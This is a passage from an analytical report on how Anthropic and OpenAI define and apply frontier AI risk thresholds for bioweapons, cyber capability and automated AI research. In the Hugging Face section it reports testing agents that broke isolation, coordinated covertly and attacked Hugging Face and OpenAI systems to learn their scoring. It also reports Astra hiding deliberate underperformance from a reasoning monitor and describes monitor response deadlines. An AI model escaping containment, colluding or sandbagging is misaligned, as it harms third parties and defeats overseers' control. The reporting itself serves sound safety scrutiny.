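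The company's treatment of Sonnet 4 shows how much discretion this leaves. In another test, the models worked on long virology tasks without human help. Anthropic decided that a score below 50 percent would rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, a score above 80 percent would indicate that it had, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored in between on both tasks, with 55 percent on one and 63.5 percent on the other. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it without the ASL-3 safeguards. It pointed to the lower uplift, though it had measured this on an earlier, probably less capable version, and to Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor.

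The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed too. The model scored 83 and 72 percent on the virology tasks, and outside experts found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic may well have been right about both models, but it reached its conclusions by weighing conflicting results, and a reader who knows all the cut-offs still can't work out how it weighed them.

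### From a test score to deaths

An invented example shows how a limit on uplift can follow from a judgment about deaths. Suppose that without AI, biological attacks would kill an average of 10 people a year, and that uplift multiplies this figure. A model with an uplift of 2.8 would raise it to 28, which is 18 more deaths a year. A model with an uplift of 5 would raise it to 50, which is 40 more. In general, if D is the expected number of deaths without AI and A is the number of extra deaths that someone is willing to accept, the limit on uplift is

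1 + A/D

The same limit can therefore represent very different judgments, as these made-up figures show.

| Expected deaths a year without AI | Extra deaths accepted | Limit on uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 40 | 5 times |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1.018 times |

Someone who learns only that the limit is 2.8 can't tell whether the company accepted 18 extra deaths or 1,800. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks, so they want companies to express added risk in absolute terms. Anthropic attributed its two reference values to a "threat analysis" but gave no number of deaths alongside them.

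The example also treats the ratio between two test scores as if it multiplied deaths. That requires several assumptions:

- A plan that scores 2.5 times as high is 2.5 times as likely to work. This is doubtful, because an attack requires a chain of steps. If the score were the chance of getting each of five independent steps right, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 0.1 percent to about 10 percent, an increase of 100 times. But all participants in the trial made critical errors, so perhaps none of their plans would have worked and the real uplift was zero.
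- A written plan predicts success in a laboratory. Experts surveyed on this generally told Anthropic that hands-on skill matters, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security.
- Paid participants with two days to spend resemble people who might work on an attack for months or years.
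- AI doesn't change how many people try. If a better model also doubled the number of attempts, the expected deaths would double again.
- An attack that succeeds with AI kills as many people as one that succeeds without it.
- The control group represents the right alternative. Anthropic compared its models with the tools available in 2023, so help that people could already get from another company's newer model would count as uplift.
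- Attackers can use the model without its safeguards, as the participants did.

Some of these assumptions make the danger look too large and others make it look too small. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence. It said it had kept a similar limit for the trial to be conservative. That is reasonable if practical obstacles make the real uplift smaller than the uplift measured in the trial, but it doesn't help if AI leads more people to try. Anthropic also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025) examines whether such tests measure the danger from amateurs at all.

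Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story carried by WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. This evidence makes it harder to assume that nobody will try to develop such weapons, but it doesn't show how many people would have tried without AI or how many would have succeeded.

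### How the thresholds changed in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

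The new policy has two thresholds for weapons, and neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons. The lower threshold covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. It keeps the 2025 wording about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but now applies only to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that cross this threshold.

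The higher threshold, for "novel" weapons, has changed more. In 2025 it applied to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by speeding up existing processes or designing new weapons. Since 26 May 2026 it has applied to models that can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that "functionally substitute" replaced "significantly help". A model that cut a well-funded team's work from three years to one, but left the team still needing a leading specialist, would significantly help the team without substituting for the specialist.

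Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". The new version is more specific. Its footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, working without the help of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. They also specify consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This gives the public about half of a risk threshold, because it states the severity of the harm but not the probability of it that Anthropic would accept.

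Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He also expects AI companies to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance. The timing could suggest that Anthropic did this, because it released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the new wording took effect. But there is no evidence that a model had crossed the old threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged in April 2026 that this model, then its most capable, had probably crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

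Anthropic reached similar conclusions about its next models. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but applied protections for both. The article argues that gaps in measurement make a finding of "not crossed" more likely, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this bias. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model could not replace the specialists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this conclusion depended heavily on tests that require a lot of human work.

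Anthropic was therefore still cautious about safeguards in 2026, as it had been with Opus 4. But the threshold matters less when Anthropic applies protections to a model it reports as below it. If a model crossed the threshold, the company would be committed to extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advising policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. The more demanding standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model, is only a recommendation for the industry.

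In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic again treated its models as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It rated the risks from both non-novel and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. It also raised its February rating for non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low" after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog rud.is. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Without them, readers can tell that Anthropic's estimate rose but not by how much.

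Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic must consult when it changes the policy. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The Trust can demand an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the August report. The policy requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing both weapons thresholds would not be enough to require one.

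### What Anthropic could publish

Anthropic leaves out some details partly because they could help an attacker. It withheld some test results and thresholds from the Opus 4 system card as sensitive, though it gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. Even Anthropic sees little of the results of nuclear weapons testing, because the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests the models and shares only high-level results with the company. Anthropic has also removed commercially sensitive material from its risk reports, which protects the company more than the public.

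The other reason is that the science is immature. In the current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, the company had set its threshold on one virology test at 22.1 percent, the average score of human experts. By the time it tested Opus 4, an older Claude model had already passed that score, and Anthropic no longer considered the test informative.

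These are good reasons not to publish a grading rubric for weapons plans or promise years ahead to use a particular test. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the value judgments. Anthropic could state how many extra expected deaths a year it would accept, and whether it would accept more from a model that also sped up vaccine research. It could say what yearly probability of a catastrophe it means by "low", and how confident it must be before it rules a threshold out. None of this would help anyone make a weapon. Uncertain science makes it hard to know whether a model is within a limit, but it doesn't prevent a company from saying what the limit is. Koessler and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals of 1983 as an example of a regulator consulting the public on such limits. The Commission also compared the risks of nuclear power with those of its main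 competitor, coal.

A company might reasonably fear bad press if it published the number of deaths it considered acceptable. The number could also look more precise than the evidence behind it. A rough range would avoid much of that false precision, and a legislator who would tolerate 20 expected deaths a year but not 2,000 would still know whether to object.

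## OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability

In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Anthropic had earlier been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out which protections would be strong enough. It paused part of the work, announced that it would rewrite the framework, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI didn't change the definition of Critical, but the duty to halt turned out to be more flexible because OpenAI could decide for itself when it had done enough.

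### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Putting these on the same level implies an exchange rate between lives and money, which OpenAI doesn't explain. Like Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the definition gives no probability of harm that the company would accept.

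A model has High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, which have some defences, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", with suitable tools but no human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

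Testers can count the exploits that a model produces, but somebody at OpenAI has to decide how many systems are "many" and whether a web browser is a "critical" one.

A High model needs protection against theft, as well as safeguards against misuse before its release and against its own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use. A Critical model also needs safeguards throughout development, since it could do damage before anyone outside OpenAI had access to it. The framework gives pages of examples of High safeguards but none of Critical ones. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

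The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, and OpenAI decides when it has done that. This makes the halt more like the police officer at the roadside than Latour's speed bump.

### Who decides, and the clause on rivals

The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. The board is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, though an internal one. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people who decide whether to release a model also decide whether to change the rule it must meet.

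One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

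These conditions rule out a secret race to the bottom, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its protections a lot. Suppose OpenAI's protections scored 8 out of 10. If a rival released a similar model that scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is also easiest to meet when the rival's model has already made the world more dangerous, which could lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

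OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's rating. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary judgment of whether safeguards are sufficient. The risk from a competitor's model could therefore influence that judgment without requiring OpenAI to make a public acknowledgement.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

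In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and stopped repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which it now called a flawed approach. Stopping was reasonable, because a model trained to refuse can fail a test of its abilities even though a determined attacker could still get at them. OpenAI now judges whether all the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This change replaced a score with a judgment, the reverse of what happened in most of the cases so far.

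OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics that have no thresholds. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because OpenAI took seriously the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. But it objected that the document wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It also raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones.

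### From the Hugging Face break-in to the pause

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating. The model led to a dispute under California's frontier AI law. In July, the company was testing how well unreleased models could attack software, with safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The agents got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

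METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. California later sued the company over the break-in.

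Astra had no part in the incident. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had rated its earlier models High at most. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release it had at first limited at the US government's request. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

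On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many experiments with Astra that didn't yet meet new security rules. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun rewriting it.

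The new monitoring system also has settings, including deadlines for responding to alerts. Classifiers monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system detects a concern. Shorter deadlines would limit the damage an agent could do but interrupt more harmless research. By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. This shortens the time needed to stop the model, but not the time staff have to decide whether to stop it.

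### What the 20 percent buys

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers, not to the company's total computing. OpenAI noted that the figure varies a lot between tasks. At 20 percent, if the company had 1,200 chips, it could use 1,000 to run agents and 200 to monitor them, and would get a sixth less work from the chips than without monitoring.

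Paying this cost implies a view about how much a break-in matters. Suppose the monitored computing costs $500 million a year, so that monitoring costs another $100 million, and that monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in from 3 percent to 1 percent. Monitoring is then worth its cost if a break-in would do at least $5 billion of damage:

$100 million / 0.02 = $5 billion

These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published how many dollars it spends on monitoring or how much it expects monitoring to reduce the risk. Without those figures, we can tell from the 20 percent that OpenAI was willing to give up a noticeable amount of research, but not how highly it values safety. The 20 percent also isn't the most OpenAI would give up, and it leaves out losses from the delays. A company might count only its own losses from a break-in, while a regulator would also count Hugging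 Face's.

Before July, OpenAI had also implicitly weighed safety against computing power. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. This saved computing power, but it left the agents that attacked Hugging Face without a monitor.

### How OpenAI settled the rating

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It published most of the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

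Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this score was too high, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra also found and used two zero-days during that test.

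The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

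An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's result to argue for a High rating. The definition requires "many" hardened critical systems, and the company's own experts had described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which counts against the idea that it interprets definitions to suit its products. But a Critical rating was also less disruptive than the word "halt" suggests, because OpenAI already believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

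Those safeguards addressed both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Without any other protection, Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 of these requests still succeeded, so OpenAI added classifiers and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs.

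OpenAI also restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with a programme for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw with ordinary access, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Astra's danger therefore depends heavily on whom OpenAI decides to trust. The company warned that its safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

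One safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When testers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11 percent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect this behavior in Astra, though it had no evidence that Astra would attempt it without instructions. Still, a company that uses capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know that the results reflect the model's full ability.

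### The old wording and the new

OpenAI rated Astra under the April 2025 framework, which it linked to in its announcement. The table compares the relevant clauses with what the company wrote or did in 2026.

| Clause | April 2025 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First route to Critical | A "tool-augmented" model finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems | Same wording without "tool-augmented" |
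| Second route to Critical | A model plans and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Same wording |
| Development | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Two-week pause for some training, largest run on hold until 28 August, smaller runs allowed |
| Release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Same test |
| Revision | OpenAI expects to update the framework before a model reaches Critical | Rewrite announced on 18 August, but OpenAI rated Astra under the old text |
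| Weaker rivals | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on certain conditions | Not invoked |

The missing words "tool-augmented" make no practical difference, because OpenAI said that Astra reaches this level "with the right tools and access". The development clause is harder to assess. OpenAI can argue that the duty to halt began only when it rated Astra Critical, and that it had set the new requirements by then. A critic can answer that OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before announcing the rating, and had continued smaller runs while it couldn't rule out Critical. The framework doesn't settle this. It requires extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but mentions a halt only for a model that reaches the threshold.

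OpenAI described Astra's protections at length, but it appears not to have published a general standard for Critical like the one it has for High. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules.

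### Did the threshold bind OpenAI?

A sceptic would say that a rule doesn't bind a company that can revise it whenever a model approaches the threshold. OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after it first admitted that Astra might be Critical. It had had 16 months since April 2025 to specify a Critical standard, but did so when a valuable product was waiting. By then, each extra week of caution had a visible cost, which gave leadership a reason to find the safeguards sufficient.

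The opposite reading is that nobody could have written a good rule in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. The July break-in also exposed a weakness in the thresholds, because models that OpenAI had not rated Critical did serious damage during testing. A company that learned this and left its rules unchanged would be negligent. The changes OpenAI has described so far mostly add requirements, such as monitoring more of its training and keeping risky experiments off the internet.

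The second reading better explains why OpenAI began a rewrite, but it doesn't explain why the company left the Critical standard blank for so long. OpenAI couldn't have known in 2025 which attacks Astra would be able to carry out. But it could have decided, without having the model, how often safeguards may fail or who besides its own leadership must agree before development resumes.

The threshold had some effect, since OpenAI delayed a product and gave up computing power, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the threshold. The company attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, so it might have paused even without a rule about Critical models.

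### What a public record would need

Anyone choosing between these readings would need the complete old and new texts, with a reason for each change, and could then apply both texts to Astra. If the new text allows OpenAI to continue developing Astra or to release it, and the old text does not, the revision removed an obstacle. If the new text is stricter than the old one, it is hard to argue that OpenAI made the revision to avoid the old requirements.

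The dates on which OpenAI set its standards also matter. The framework calls for OpenAI to choose a method for measuring each safeguard and a level it must reach. In announcing Astra's rating, the company reported that the model refused 91.5 percent of hostile requests, but not what percentage was required. Astra passed a test if the Safety Advisory Group set a pass mark of 90 percent in July, but not if the group set the mark after seeing the result. The same applies to the Critical standard, which OpenAI could have finished before or after it knew how well the safeguards worked.

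The record should also list which training OpenAI paused, which it continued and who approved each restart. It should include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, whether leadership followed it, and any dissent. OpenAI has published a summary of its internal report on the safeguards and withheld details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a sound reason to withhold how a classifier works, but not when a decision was made or whether anyone disagreed with it.

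Outside experts could check the sensitive parts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. If OpenAI also gave them the dated drafts of the Critical standard, they could report, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, whether the standard was written before the test results came in.

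## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

METR has already examined one safety threshold from inside a company. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this, which the company can reach if AI doubles its pace of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had. Both statements can be true, but whether progress has doubled depends on what Anthropic measures, which years it compares with and how sure it has to be. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

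### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic set this threshold because faster AI research could make the other dangers in its policy, such as help with biological weapons, arrive very quickly. The threshold as written covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. But for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to its models' strengths.

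The first route is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, for example, a model that did the same work for $5 billion would count. This wide margin makes the threshold cautious, because Anthropic would reach it well before replacing its staff made commercial sense.

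Replacing researchers with a model would be a handoff in Mulligan and Nissenbaum's sense, and Anthropic's wording treats the researchers' function as producing research. Employees have a second function under the same policy, because those who read the unredacted risk reports can object if the public version leaves out too much. If models did all the research, far fewer people would be able to object, but the threshold compares only work and cost.

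The second route concerns the company's pace of progress, whichever models are responsible for it. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

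### Earlier thresholds and the staff survey

Until March 2025, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", the combined gains from more computing power and better algorithms. Anthropic then split these into two thresholds, and from that point its models were approaching the lower one, for entry-level work.

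On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its February risk report, Anthropic cited one source of this subjective evidence, a survey of employees about how they used the model.

METR reviewed that report and thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence, but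 it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had fewer complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence on whether Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that evidence generally clear.

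Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy and raised the threshold, which it had struggled to rule out for that model. A model now has to be able to replace the whole research staff to cross it, whereas replacing an entry-level researcher used to be enough. The change reduced safety less than this might suggest, because the main consequence of crossing the old threshold was a duty to write a detailed case that the model wouldn't pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold. But the public did lose an early warning, and Anthropic itself writes in the current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

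### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows by a factor of 3 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The effective scale of the models then grows by

3 × 3 = 9

and over two years it grows by 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years into one, so the yearly factor has to rise from 9 to 81, not to 18.

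If AI speeds up only the research, computing power still grows by a factor of 3. Algorithms then have to improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. In this example, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

The researchers have to speed up by even more, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that helps them think and write code doesn't supply more of it. A simple economic model treats the two inputs as equally important:

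pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. She raises her guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues who all have to coordinate. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and a different weight on computing power would change it a lot.

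So doubling progress is a much more demanding test than doubling productivity, and for a few weeks Anthropic's policy could be read as setting either one. The February 2026 version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out the ambiguity, and on 2 April Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant progress in capabilities. It said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

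The two readings would probably have given different results within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to correct for coding being only part of the job. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. But if he is right, Anthropic had passed a threshold of doubled productivity by June, while in August it still reported that progress had not doubled.

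Anthropic had a good reason to measure progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity. The danger comes from how soon powerful models arrive, and researchers who produce more code don't necessarily produce better models. But this choice gives up some warning time, because a rise in productivity is visible during the research, before a new model exists to show a rise in capabilities.

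### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which METR dated from the day most employees could use them. METR did not ask to try these models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

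Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

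Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The estimate from this index depends heavily on the method of analysis.

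| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range under METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The earlier estimate of 1.7 comes from a system card that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He argues that someone who saw only the public models could have mistaken the change for a single jump, and that the internal models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible. Outsiders who wait for releases therefore see the trend later than the company does.

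The widest range comes from an assumption about task difficulty. Suppose one model can do school mathematics, the next can do university mathematics and a third can do research. Whether the second step was bigger than the first depends on how far apart the three levels are, and nobody has a way to measure that. Brinsa reports that METR found most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out the uncertainty about task difficulty.

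METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent acceleration smaller than it looks. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, so that comparing Anthropic with them would be misleading. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated: models score too close to the maximum for further improvement to show. Two weeks later, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' AI R&D abilities were also getting harder to measure.

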